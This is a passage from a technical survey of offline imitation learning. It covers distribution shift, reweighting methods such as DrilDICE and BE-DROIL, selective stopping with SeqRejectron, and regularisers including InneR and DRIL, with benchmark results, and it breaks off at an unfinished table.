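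$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \max\big\{\, r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[\hat V_{h+1}(s')] - \Gamma_h(s,a),\; 0 \,\big\}.$$

Here $\hat T$ is the estimated transition, $\hat V_{h+1}$ the estimated value of the next state, and $\Gamma_h$ an upper limit on the error that $\hat T$ causes. After $K$ rounds with $N$ expert demonstrations, the shortfall for the worst reward in the set is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

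$$\frac{H^2 d}{\sqrt K} + \frac{H^{3/2} d}{\sqrt N} + 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $d$ is now the number of features that describe the environment. More computation shrinks the first term and more demonstrations shrink the second. The third is the uncertainty that the extra data leave along the expert's path.

This bound holds for any extra data, but if the data miss the expert's path, the third term is too large for the bound to be useful. Liu and colleagues also proved that every offline method must face some uncertainty of this kind, although their lower bound is smaller by factors that include $H$ and $\sqrt d$. They then assume that the extra data cover the expert's average features in every direction, up to a constant factor, which makes the third term fall as $H^2 d^{3/2}/\sqrt{M}$ with $M$ extra recordings. As with MILO, the extra data need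 not cover states off the expert's path.

With enough such data, the bound improves by a factor of $\sqrt{Hd}$ over the expert's demonstrations alone. Even the three-state road has $d = 18$, one feature for each combination of state, action and next state, so for $H = 100$ the bound shrinks by a factor of about 42. In Liu and colleagues' example of a large enough dataset, the number of extra recordings per demonstration is of order $d^2H$, or 32,400 here.

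The guarantee also assumes that transitions and rewards are linear in features known in advance. An engineer training a neural network on camera images cannot check this assumption. In finite tasks, cloning has the stronger guarantee when there are enough demonstrations, because Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for cloning falls as $1/N$, while PGAP's falls only as $1/\sqrt N$, regardless of the amount of extra data.

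## Skewed demonstration data and changed environments

Extra demonstrations can teach a policy to recover from its own errors, but distribution shift can also arise before the policy makes any. The demonstrations may overrepresent some states and underrepresent others, or the environment may have changed since the expert acted in it.

### Uneven sampling

Suppose each run lasts 10 steps. It starts at a fork, where the expert turns left or right with equal probability, and continues for nine steps along the chosen road. The cameras on the right road record more often, so 90% of the recorded road steps come from that road. The fork still supplies a tenth of all recorded steps, and half of those are left turns.

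A method that matches occupancy measures is trained to reproduce these frequencies. The policy with the smallest KL divergence from the recorded distribution turns right 88% of the time, because turning right more often increases its time on the right road. Cloning learns the correct probability of one half, because it uses only the proportions of actions within each state.

The skew still harms cloning indirectly. The expert spends 45% of its time on the left road, but only 9% of the data comes from there, so mistakes on that road add little to the loss. A flexible policy with plenty of data can fit both roads, but a policy that can't fit both will make most of its mistakes on the left one.

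Cloning also loses its guarantee when the demonstration data are skewed. In the earlier junction example, the learner averages 10 wrong actions per run. Ross and Bagnell's bound gives exactly this number when the junction makes up one in 100 recorded steps. If it makes up only one in 10,000, the measured error falls to 0.00001 and the same formula gives 0.1, although the learner drives as badly as before. Seo and colleagues use this construction to show that a low loss on skewed data does not guarantee a small shortfall.

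### DrilDICE

Seo and colleagues' method, DrilDICE, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, keeps the cloning loss but changes how much each state counts. It is a form of distributionally robust training, which minimises the error under the worst distribution in a chosen set, called the uncertainty set, instead of the error on the data.

Let $C_\pi(s)$ be the learner's error in state $s$, and $d_D$ the distribution of the recordings. DrilDICE solves

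$$\min_\pi \max_d\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[C_\pi(s)\big] - \alpha\, D_f(d \,\|\, d_D)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{\bar s, \bar a} T(s \mid \bar s, \bar a)\, d(\bar s, \bar a) \quad \text{for every } s,$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The penalty $D_f$ measures the distance from the data, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps $d$ closer to them. The constraint, known as the Bellman flow constraint, requires the time spent in a state to equal the time that starts there plus the time that flows in from other states. If every bend follows a straight stretch, for example, no policy can spend all its time in bends.

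The expert's distribution satisfies the flow constraint. If it is also close enough to the data to be in the uncertainty set, the shortfall is at most $H^2$ times the worst error in the set. The constraint tightens this bound by making the set smaller without removing the expert's distribution.

To solve the inner problem, DrilDICE learns a function $\nu(s)$ that enforces the constraint and roughly measures the imitation error still to come. Each recorded step then gets the weight

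$$w = \max\Big\{0,\ (f')^{-1}\Big(\frac{e}{\alpha}\Big)\Big\}, \qquad e = C_\pi(s) + \gamma\,\nu(s') - \nu(s),$$

where $f$ is the function that defines the penalty. Training alternates between updating $\nu$ and cloning the recorded actions with these weights. In the continuous-control tests, Seo and colleagues used a smooth version of total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It gives $w = \max\{0,\ 1 + \tanh^{-1}(2e/\alpha)\}$. A step with $e/\alpha = 0.4$ then counts 2.1 times, and a step with $e/\alpha = -0.4$ drops out entirely. With the more common $\chi^2$ penalty, the same steps would have weights of 1.4 and 0.6.

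In the ideal case, where the expert is deterministic and the recordings include every state it visits, the constraint alone removes the skew. Because the weights can only rescale recorded state-action pairs, the expert's distribution is then the only one that satisfies the constraint, and there are no alternatives from which to choose a worst case. An exact matching method would also be safe here; it failed at the fork because the expert chose at random there.

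In practice the constraint holds only approximately. Because the continuous-control data contained few starting states, Seo and colleagues also treated every recorded state as a possible start. This reintroduces some of the skew, since the skewed data then determine where runs begin.

### How the robust objectives differ

The two main alternatives to DrilDICE leave out the flow constraint. Adversarially weighted cloning (AW-BC) allows any distribution of states, so it can put all the weight on the single state with the largest error. Distributionally robust behavioural cloning (DR-BC) allows any distribution within a total variation distance $\rho$ of the data. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed DR-BC in *Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning*.

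Suppose a policy makes no errors on straight road, which is 90% of the data, and has an error of 0.2 in bends, which are the other 10%. Its average error on the data is 0.02. With $\rho = 0.1$, DR-BC moves 0.1 of the total probability from straight road to bends, which raises the average error to 0.04. AW-BC puts all the probability on bends, which raises it to 0.2. DrilDICE also requires that a car could actually spend that much time in bends.

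A fifth method, OptiDICE-BC, is a control. It has the same constraint and penalty as DrilDICE but picks the distribution with the smallest error instead of the largest.

### Tests on skewed recordings

Four Rooms is a grid world of four connected rooms in which the agent walks from a start to a goal. Seo and colleagues resampled the expert's recordings so that one room or one action made up 40% of the data. Before resampling, room 3 accounted for 8.9% and upward moves for 8.0%. The policies were linear models that could not fit every state. Scores are averages over 50 repetitions, scaled so that random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100.

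| Average score (worst quarter of runs) | Too much of Room 3 | Too many upward moves |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 88.5 (55.3) | 85.0 (43.9) |
| DemoDICE, expert data only | 89.7 (59.6) | 87.2 (51.0) |
| AW-BC | 88.7 (55.5) | 84.9 (43.4) |
| DR-BC | 88.7 (55.9) | 85.0 (43.9) |
| OptiDICE-BC | 94.2 (76.8) | 92.1 (68.3) |
| DrilDICE | 95.0 (80.2) | 93.2 (72.9) |

When the demonstrations over-represented Room 3, behavior cloning chose the right action in 26 of that room's 27 states but did worse elsewhere. DrilDICE had the best average in all eight settings. OptiDICE-BC was never more than 1.2 points behind, even though it optimizes for the best case. This suggests that the flow constraint probably produced most of the gain here.

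The continuous-control tests used expert recordings of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. In 18 settings, Seo and colleagues changed the proportion of records near a typical state or action. In another 12, they sampled more from particular parts of each recording. DrilDICE had the highest average score in 17 of the first 18 settings and 11 of the other 12, with five training runs per setting.

| Data | Cloning | DR-BC | DrilDICE |
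|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 50% near the typical state | 35.4 | 36.7 | 67.1 |
| Walker2d, 50% near the typical state | 22.9 | 45.1 | 73.7 |
| HalfCheetah, 50% near the typical state | 38.0 | 26.2 | 55.0 |
| Walker2d, mostly early steps | 61.5 | 57.3 | 84.3 |
| Walker2d, mostly late steps | 8.1 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mostly late steps | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.7 |

DR-BC beat cloning in only 9 of the first 18 settings, so a worst-case objective is not in itself an improvement. Reweighting barely helped in the case in the last row, probably because the data contained too few early steps for any weights to compensate.

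The form of the penalty mattered as much as the constraint. Switching to a softened $\chi^2$ penalty lowered DrilDICE's score on Walker2d from 73.7 to 30.5, below DR-BC's 45.1, and raised OptiDICE-BC's score on Hopper from 8.6 to 24.4. The large gap between best-case and worst-case weighting in these tests is therefore partly due to a penalty that suited DrilDICE.

Seo and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same and that every recorded action is right. Changed dynamics need a different uncertainty set.

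### Training for the worst change in dynamics

Panaganti and colleagues developed DR-BC for changes in the environment, such as a heavier load or more friction. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, describe the underlying problem as

$$\min_\pi \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_E^T}\big[\ell(\pi(s), \pi_E(s))\big],$$

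where $d_E^T$ is the distribution of states the expert would visit under the transitions $T$. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains all transitions that differ from the recorded environment's by at most $\rho'$ in total variation, for every state and action. The only data needed are expert demonstrations from the original environment.

An offline learner cannot sample from the changed environments, so DR-BC uses a set of state distributions instead. A change of $\rho'$ in the transitions moves the expert's state distribution by at most $\gamma\rho'/(1-\gamma)$ in total variation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 0.099 for a change of 0.001 and 0.99 for a change of 0.01. Total variation is at most 1, so in the second case the set contains almost every distribution and DR-BC becomes nearly as pessimistic as AW-BC.

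BE-DROIL, from Agrawal and colleagues, reduces this pessimism with a flow constraint like DrilDICE's. It reweights triples of state, action and next state, so the constraint no longer involves the unknown transitions. Agrawal and colleagues changed gravity, joint stiffness, motor range and similar properties in simulations of four robots. On Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, BE-DROIL lost less return than DR-BC, and cloning deteriorated fastest. On HalfCheetah, BE-DROIL lost more than DR-BC as damping and friction increased. BE-DROIL used settings tuned on Ant for all four robots, while DR-BC had separate settings for each.

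Both methods have two limits. First, like other reweighting methods, they cannot add states missing from the data, such as an unrecorded skid. Second, the objective measures agreement with a fixed expert policy. A good driver would brake earlier on an icy road, so a policy that perfectly copies the dry-road driver would have zero error by this measure and still crash. The guarantee therefore bounds the imitation error for changes within the set, but not the loss of return.

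### Choosing a robust policy from a pretrained model

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) applies the same idea to behaviour foundation models. Such a model first trains on a large set of exploratory recordings, without rewards or a particular task. It learns a family of policies $\pi_z$, each identified by a short list of numbers $z$. To imitate an expert, the standard method searches for the $z$ whose policy best fits a few demonstrations. Robust task inference changes only this search, not the pretrained model.

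The simpler version, RBFM-Light, uses the same kind of uncertainty set as DR-BC. With $\ell_z(s)$ as the error of $\pi_z$ in state $s$, and $\varepsilon$ as the radius of the set, it solves

$$\min_{z,\,\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_D}\big[(\ell_z(s) - \lambda)_+\big] + \varepsilon\,\big(\max_s \ell_z(s) - \lambda\big)_+ + \lambda,$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise, and the maximum covers only recorded states. For the road with bends and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best $\lambda$ is 0 and the objective is $0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, as before. The other version, RBFM-Heavy, adds BE-DROIL's flow constraint.

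Both versions need exploratory data and a few demonstrations, all from the original environment. Pretraining used up to a million recorded transitions, and each task had four demonstrations. The tests covered 12 tasks for three simulated bodies under changes such as weaker motors, extra weight and tilted gravity. Both versions lost less return than the standard search as the changes grew, and RBFM-Heavy generally did best. On the walking robot with added weight, both also outperformed DR-BC and BE-DROIL throughout.

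Part of that advantage comes from pretraining, since even the standard search beat DR-BC and BE-DROIL when the added weight was small. With only 100,000 exploratory transitions, there was no clear difference between the searches. The demonstrations came from a behaviour foundation model, which may also favour learners of that type.

Once the model exists, the search takes 5 minutes for RBFM-Light and 10 for RBFM-Heavy, while DR-BC and BE-DROIL take more than five hours per task, so it is practical to try several radii. The radius sets the trade-off between returns in the original environment and robustness to change. On one jumping task, a small radius gave higher returns in the original environment, but they dropped sharply once the ground became softer or harder. A large radius made the decline more gradual but modestly lowered returns in the original environment. Agrawal and colleagues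 chose 0.8 as the best compromise by comparing results in the changed environment, which an engineer with only the original recordings could not do.

### Stopping instead of guessing

A policy could also stop when it reaches a state unlike any in its data. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) call this selective imitation in *Learning When to Stop*, and they place no limit on how much the dynamics may change. Their learner has ordinary demonstrations from the original environment and recordings of the same expert in the new environment that show the states but not the actions. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows where good drivers go but not how they steer.

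The method, SeqRejectron, works as follows for deterministic policies:

1. Find all the candidate policies that agree with every recorded action, and pick one of them, $\pi_0$, to act.
2. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a few of the other candidates as validators.
3. Run $\pi_0$, and stop in the first state where any validator would choose a different action.

The expert's policy is one of the candidates, but the learner does not know which one. If some validator departs from $\pi_0$ no later than the expert would, $\pi_0$ has copied the expert exactly until the run stops. If $K+1$ policies are drawn at random from the same distribution, the chance that the last one drawn departs from $\pi_0$ before all the others is at most $1/(K+1)$ on any given run. Goel and colleagues use this to prove that about $1/\rho$ validators suffice for a failure rate of $\rho$, regardless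 of the horizon or the number of candidates.

The guarantee is that the policy rarely stops in the original environment and that, in the new one, its cost is only slightly higher than the expert's until it stops. With $n$ recordings of each kind, the stopping rate and the excess cost (as a fraction of the largest possible cost of a run) both shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$.

With a million candidate policies, the theorem requires about 190,000 demonstrations and 1.9 million state-only recordings to keep both quantities below 5% with 95% confidence. In an unchanged environment, cloning had a similar guarantee with only 1,000 demonstrations. For random policies, SeqRejectron stops when the accumulated difference between $\pi_0$ and a validator exceeds a budget, and the bound shrinks even more slowly as data is added. If no candidate equals the expert and the best one departs from it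 in 1% of runs, the bound grows by a term on the order of 10%.

The guarantee does not ensure that the policy keeps running in the new environment. The stopping rate there can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of the expert's runs in the two environments, so after a large change the policy may stop in nearly every run.

### What happened when the policy handed over

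Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version with 30 labelled demonstrations. When the policy stopped, an expert trained in both environments took over. The table shows how much of the gap in return between $\pi_0$ and the expert the method closed.

| Task | Change | Gap closed | Runs stopped in the original environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
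| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Because the expert finishes the run, these scores depend on its skill as well as on when the run was stopped. They do not measure what happens if nobody takes over. The tests were also not fully offline, because Goel and colleagues used 100 new runs in the original environment to set the stopping budget.

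Choosing validators carefully made a clear difference only on Pendulum. With stops limited to 5% of the original runs, SeqRejectron left 0.2% of the gap open there, while a random committee left 27%. On the other four tasks, random committees and a simple vote among the candidates did about as well as SeqRejectron. The validators' ability to disagree with $\pi_0$ in the new states mattered more. On BipedalWalker, validators that were retrained copies of $\pi_0$ closed 16% of the gap, compared with 51% for validators trained to disagree on the new recordings.

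Stopping helped little when the change did not lead to unfamiliar states. The method closed only 11–14% of the gap with BipedalWalker's torque at 60%, or with added wind. It closed none after a single shove at the start, because the later states looked like those in the demonstrations. In a version of Space Invaders with a different expert, a late handover did worse than letting $\pi_0$ continue.

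### Robustness or stopping

The choice between a robust policy and selective imitation depends first on whether the engineer can anticipate the shift. If a robot will carry loads of known weight, an uncertainty set can allow for them, and a robust policy keeps working without anyone to take over. If the set is too small, the guarantee no longer applies, and the policy gives no warning. Selective imitation doesn't require a limit on the shift, but it requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, which may not exist before the system goes into use.

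It also matters whether stopping is safe. A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stop and wait for help, but a two-legged robot that stops mid-stride may fall. The basic guarantee ignores all costs after the stop, so a car that halts in the fast lane can satisfy it. Goel and colleagues also prove a bound for the whole run when an expert takes over, but they assume the expert can do so at any moment and at no cost.

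These guarantees are of little use if the engineer can neither anticipate the change nor stop the system safely. In that case, the policy needs new data. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* proposes detecting the shift and then learning from the robot's own runs, which is no longer offline imitation.

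## What common regularisers change in an imitation policy

Many policies fit the same recordings about equally well. A regulariser is a term or constraint in the training objective that favours some of these policies over others, so engineers can use one to influence which policy training selects even when they cannot collect new data. Most regularisers come from supervised learning or reinforcement learning, where covariate shift was not the main concern.

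| Acts on | Regulariser | Term added to the loss | Failure it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Weight decay | $\lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$ | Overfitting |
| Network weights | Dropout | None; training switches off each unit with probability $p$ | Overfitting |
| Smoothness of a discriminator or value function | Gradient penalty | $\lambda(\lVert \nabla D \rVert - k)^2$ | Unstable training |
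| Smoothness of any network | Orthogonal regularisation | $\lambda \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ | Unstable training |
| Smoothness of the policy | Jacobian penalty | $\lambda \lVert \partial \pi / \partial s \rVert^2$ | Overreaction to noisy inputs |
| Action probabilities | Entropy bonus | $-\lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\pi)$ | Overconfidence |
| Action probabilities | Label smoothing, KL to a reference policy | $\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\Vert\, \pi)$ | Overconfidence |
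| Agreement within an ensemble | DRIL | $\mathrm{Var}_i[\pi_i(a \mid s)]$, averaged over rollouts | Drift into unfamiliar states |

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation term, $\theta$ is the set of all the network's weights, $w_i$ is a row of one weight matrix, $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy (a measure of randomness), $r$ is the reference policy, and $\pi_i$ is one policy in the ensemble. Only DRIL directly targets states outside the demonstrations, and it needs rollouts to do so.

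### Terms computed on recorded states

A regularisation term computed only on recorded states affects the policy's behaviour in other states only through the way the network generalises. The earlier pair of systems with identical recordings illustrates this. The learner's policy is $u = ax - 0.6y$, and the data contain no information about $a$ because $x$ is always 0. Weight decay sets $a = 0$, the smallest weight. A deviation in $x$ then grows by 40% per step in system A and shrinks by 10% per step in system B. Weight decay changes the policy's behaviour in unseen states, but it favours small weights regardless of which system is the real one.

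Weight decay can also do harm when the data do determine the right policy. On the sloping road, where $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$, the expert plays $u = -0.7x$. Suppose the learner fits $u = kx$ by minimising $v(k+0.7)^2 + \lambda k^2$, where $v$ is the average squared distance from the centre line in the recordings. The solution is

$$k = -0.7\,\frac{v}{v+\lambda}.$$

The car returns to the centre only if $k$ is below $-0.2$, which requires $\lambda < 2.5v$. If the recorded positions typically lie a millimetre from the centre, $v$ is about $10^{-6}$, and a $\lambda$ of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ makes the car unstable. With the noisy recordings, which spread over 0.2 metres, the car is stable for any $\lambda$ below 0.1. Rescaling the inputs to a standard size, as engineers often do, also avoids this particular problem.

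### Penalties on how strongly the policy reacts

Weight decay on a linear policy is the same as a penalty on its slope. For a neural network, the slope is the Jacobian $J(s) = \partial \pi / \partial s$, a matrix that gives the rate at which each component of the action changes with each component of the state.

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two penalties on the size of $J$ with plain behavioural cloning. In the simplest task, a point has to reach a goal in four dimensions, and the state also contains irrelevant random numbers. With 100 demonstrations, the cloned policy ended 0.5 units from the goal when the state had no irrelevant numbers and 7.4 units away when it had 24. Both penalties did worse than cloning throughout, and stronger penalties always increased the error, over several orders of magnitude of strength. The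 penalties shrink all of the policy's reactions, including those the task requires.

Their own regulariser, InneR, leaves the size of the reactions alone and asks similar states to ignore the same changes. With $n$ numbers in the state and $m$ in the action, each Jacobian ignores at least $n-m$ directions. InneR averages $J^\top J$ over a small group of states, usually eight, whose Jacobians are most alike. If all of them ignore the same directions, the $n-m$ smallest eigenvalues of the average are zero. The penalty is the share of the total that these eigenvalues make up,

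$$\lambda\,\frac{e_{m+1} + \dots + e_n}{e_1 + \dots + e_n},$$

where $e_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. Dividing by the total removes any incentive to shrink $J$ as a whole.

With 24 irrelevant numbers, InneR reduced the final error from 7.4 to 0.9. It also helped against causal confusion in a test with two possible goals, where the irrelevant numbers had a correlation of 0.9 with the right goal during training and none afterwards. InneR ended 3.2 units from the goal, compared with 7.0 for cloning, while the size penalties again did worse than cloning. On a real robot arm with an apple, an orange and a banana as distractions, InneR raised the average success rate on three tasks from 18% to 57%. Without the fruit, it made almost no difference (75% against 73%).

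The benefit therefore comes mainly from ignoring irrelevant inputs. InneR relies on the assumption that inputs irrelevant in one state are also irrelevant in similar states. This assumption suits a scene with stray fruit. The tests used lists of object positions as input rather than raw images. Training took five to six and a half times as long with InneR.

Limiting how strongly a policy reacts to its inputs can still help when those inputs are noisy. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) normalises the weights to cap how fast the action can change with the state. This gave more consistent robustness to altered observations than some methods that smooth the policy locally, though according to the paper, too tight a cap can prevent the policy from fitting the expert. *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies* (2021) applies its smoothness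 penalty around states the current policy visits when it is run. These are the states that matter, but collecting them requires running the policy, so the method is no longer offline.

### Entropy, label smoothing and KL terms

Label smoothing replaces the label of 1 for the recorded action with a slightly smaller number and divides the remainder among all the actions. It is a special case of a KL term. If $q$ is the expert's distribution over actions in a state and $r$ is a reference distribution, the learner minimises

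$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, \pi) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\Vert\, \pi).$$

Apart from constants, this equals $-\sum_a \big(q(a) + \lambda r(a)\big) \log \pi(a)$, which is the log loss on a mixture of expert actions and reference actions. The minimum is therefore that mixture:

$$\pi = \frac{q + \lambda r}{1 + \lambda}.$$

Label smoothing is the case where $r$ is uniform. With a deterministic expert, two actions and $\lambda = 0.1$, the expert's action gets probability $1.05/1.1 \approx 0.955$. A policy that samples its actions then completes 100 steps without deviating from the expert with probability $0.955^{100}$, or about 1%. More demonstrations don't help, because that probability is the optimum even with unlimited data.

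An entropy bonus with the same $\lambda$ is much milder. For a uniform $r$, it is equivalent to reversing the KL term to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, r)$, which stays finite when $\pi$ gives an action zero probability. The optimal probability $p$ of the expert's action then satisfies $p \log \frac{p}{1-p} = 1/\lambda$.

| Regulariser at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Probability of the expert's action | 100 steps without a deviation | 1,000 steps without a deviation |
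|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.955 | 1% | Practically never |
| KL to a reference that picks the expert's action 90% of the time | 0.991 | 40% | 0.01% |
| KL to a reference that picks it 99% of the time | 0.999 | 91% | 40% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.99995 | 99.5% | 96% |

With label smoothing, the expected number of failed steps in 100 is 4.5 if each wrong action makes only that step fail, and about 79 if the first wrong action makes that step and every later one fail.

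A policy that always takes its most likely action avoids this problem completely, because mixing in a uniform distribution doesn't change which action is most likely. Other reference distributions can change it if the expert acts randomly. For example, if there are two actions and the expert chooses one of them 55% of the time and the reference 10%, a $\lambda$ of 0.2 lowers that action's probability to 0.475, making the other action more likely.

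In return, these terms reduce overconfidence. If a state appears only once in the recordings, log loss alone pushes the probability of the recorded action towards 1, even if the expert chose at random. Smoothing also helps when the learner cannot represent the expert, where log loss has an approximation factor of about $H \log W$. Mixing every candidate policy with the uniform distribution, as above, limits this factor by keeping the probability ratio $W$ at 22 or less.

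An engineer can also compute a KL term on states from other recordings, because it doesn't require expert actions. Those states have no expert data, so the term pulls the policy towards the reference policy $r$, which helps only if $r$ behaves well there.

The evidence for regularisation terms is stronger in offline reinforcement learning than in imitation learning. In *LASER* (2026), methods with entropy regularisation clearly outperformed a version without it on 20 tasks with one or two cubes. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) tested a cloning term that keeps a driving policy close to expert-like actions. Without the term, the collision rate was 87.3% and the car completed only 21.6% of its route. With the term at full weight, the collision rate was still 48.8%, and later tests used a weight of 0.2.

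These policies maximise an estimated value, and the regulariser discourages actions with overestimated values. Plain cloning doesn't use a value estimate, so the results don't show that it would benefit as much from the regulariser.

### Gradient penalties in adversarial imitation

A gradient penalty acts on the discriminator. It usually applies at points $\hat x$ that mix a random expert pair with a random pair from the learner, and adds

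$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert \nabla D(\hat x) \rVert - k)^2\big]$$

to the discriminator's loss, with $k$ equal to 0 or 1.

To see why this helps, let $h$ be the discriminator's log-odds that a pair came from the expert. GAIL's reward is then $\log(1 + e^h)$. Without a limit on the slope, $h$ can fall from 10 to $-10$ over a tiny distance, and the reward is then close to 0 for almost everything the learner does. If the slope of $h$ is at most 1, the reward is 0.69 at a pair where $h = 0$, at least 0.31 one unit away, and at least 0.13 two units away.

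Regularising the learned cost function changes what counts as a good match to the expert. Ho and Ermon proved that each choice of regulariser corresponds to a different measure of distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. Allowing only cost functions with slope at most 1 gives the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. This distance is small if the learner steers 4.99 degrees where the expert steers 5, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence can treat the two as completely different.

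In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) argued that the penalty, which limits the slope of the learned reward, is essential for methods that reuse old rollouts. The reward in these methods is inaccurate, keeps changing during training, and is learned from data from a mixture of past policies. Its errors accumulate in the value function, which predicts reward over all later steps. In their experiments, limiting the slope was necessary and sufficient for good performance.

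### The large comparison of discriminator regularisers

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with much wider tuning in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They trained more than 500,000 policies on ten simulated tasks, five with walking and running robots and five with a robotic hand. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept. They chose dozens of settings at random for each policy. They then compared seven discriminator regularisers by roughly the score that the best of 13 random configurations would reach.

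Spectral normalisation, which limits the discriminator's slope by rescaling its weight matrices, did best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were about equal, and only slightly worse. Dropout and weight decay had to be strong, though. The best weight decay coefficient was 10, far above the usual values in supervised learning, and the best dropout rates were 50% for inputs and 75% for hidden units.

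In a second test, Orsini and colleagues fixed the other settings at their best values, retuned the discriminator's learning rate and input scaling for each regulariser, and trained 30 policies per setting. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the regularisers brought little or no improvement over using none. Blondé and colleagues had tested the same four robots with a single configuration, so their result depended on that configuration.

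A low learning rate seems to have substituted for a regulariser. Without a regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was $10^{-6}$, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. A discriminator that learns this slowly has less chance to separate the learner from the expert perfectly.

Regularisers still helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks, and they helped more with human demonstrations than with artificial ones recorded from trained policies. On the two tasks with human data, the best choice was a loss that treats the learner's state-action pairs as unlabelled, much as DWBC treats extra demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues warn that methods tuned on artificial demonstrations may do poorly on human ones.

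All these policies were trained with rollouts, and the comparison ranked them by their true return. An offline learner has access to neither rollouts nor the true return. The closest offline evidence is that ValueDICE depends on orthogonal regularisation, and in that case plain behavioural cloning matched its performance once it had weight decay.

### DRIL: using disagreement as a cost

Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, designed DRIL specifically for drift into unfamiliar states. Policies trained on the same demonstrations should agree where data are plentiful and disagree where there are none. DRIL works as follows:

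1. Train five policies by behavioural cloning, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations.
2. Find the level of disagreement that only the top 2% of recorded pairs exceed.
3. Run the learner in the environment, with a reward of $+1$ for each step below this level and $-1$ for each step above it.
4. Alternate between reinforcement learning on this reward and cloning updates on the demonstrations.

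The rollouts are essential. On the recorded states the five policies mostly agree already, so minimising their disagreement there would add almost nothing.

Brantley and colleagues proved a bound of $3\mu\kappa H\varepsilon$ on the shortfall, where $\mu$ is the shortfall caused by a single mistake. $\kappa$ is small if every state is either one the expert visits about as often as any learner would or one where the ensemble disagrees strongly. In the junction example, $\kappa$ is at most 12, because the policies' probabilities on the unseen right road are uniformly random, with a variance of 1/12. A mistake in this example loses one step, so $\mu = 1$ and the bound is $36H\varepsilon$, which is lower than cloning's $H^2\varepsilon$ for runs longer than 36 steps.

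"Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning" also simulated this example, and its method, DRIL, avoided the very bad runs that cloning sometimes produced. But the paper's version of cloning drew a policy at random from those that were plausible given the data. After one demonstration, such a policy takes the wrong turn a third of the time on average, whereas ordinary cloning would copy the recorded turn.

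The results on Atari games are more convincing. The table shows scores with three demonstrations.

| | Space Invaders | Breakout | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 257 | 3 | 690 |
| DRIL | 556 | 287 | 2,033 |
| DRIL, dropout in place of five networks | 581 | 205 | 2,125 |
| DRIL, raw variance as the cost | 422 | 71 | 1,266 |
| DRIL, no cloning updates | 102 | 78 | 538 |

The raw variance is never negative, so a step can add to the policy's penalty but never reduce it, and the policy may learn to end the game early. The cloning updates matter because a policy can stay in familiar states without matching the expert's behaviour. If the expert steps back one time in ten, a policy that always steps back can move back and forth between two recorded states forever without causing any disagreement.

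In tests on six continuous control tasks, DRIL did about as well as behavioural cloning on most of them and clearly better only on Walker2D with five or fewer demonstrations.

### DRIL with equal tuning and longer training

In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) gave each method 20 tuning trials on four simulated robots and averaged the scores over five training runs.

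| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL with a gradient penalty | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| DRIL without cloning updates | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |

DRIL kept its advantage only on Walker2D, the same robot on which Brantley and colleagues had found a gain. The comparison puts DRIL at a disadvantage, though, because Arulkumaran and Lillrank left out the cloning updates to isolate the effect of the reward. On Atari, DRIL had lost most of its score without those updates.

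*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) tests the full method on CarRacing, a driving game with camera-like images and continuous actions. It uses two experts that both scored about 900. One sampled actions that often had to be clipped to the valid range, while the other sampled only valid actions. The table gives each method's best average score over 100 tracks, with actions sampled from the policy.

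| Demonstrations | Cloning | DRIL, best moment | DRIL, end of training |
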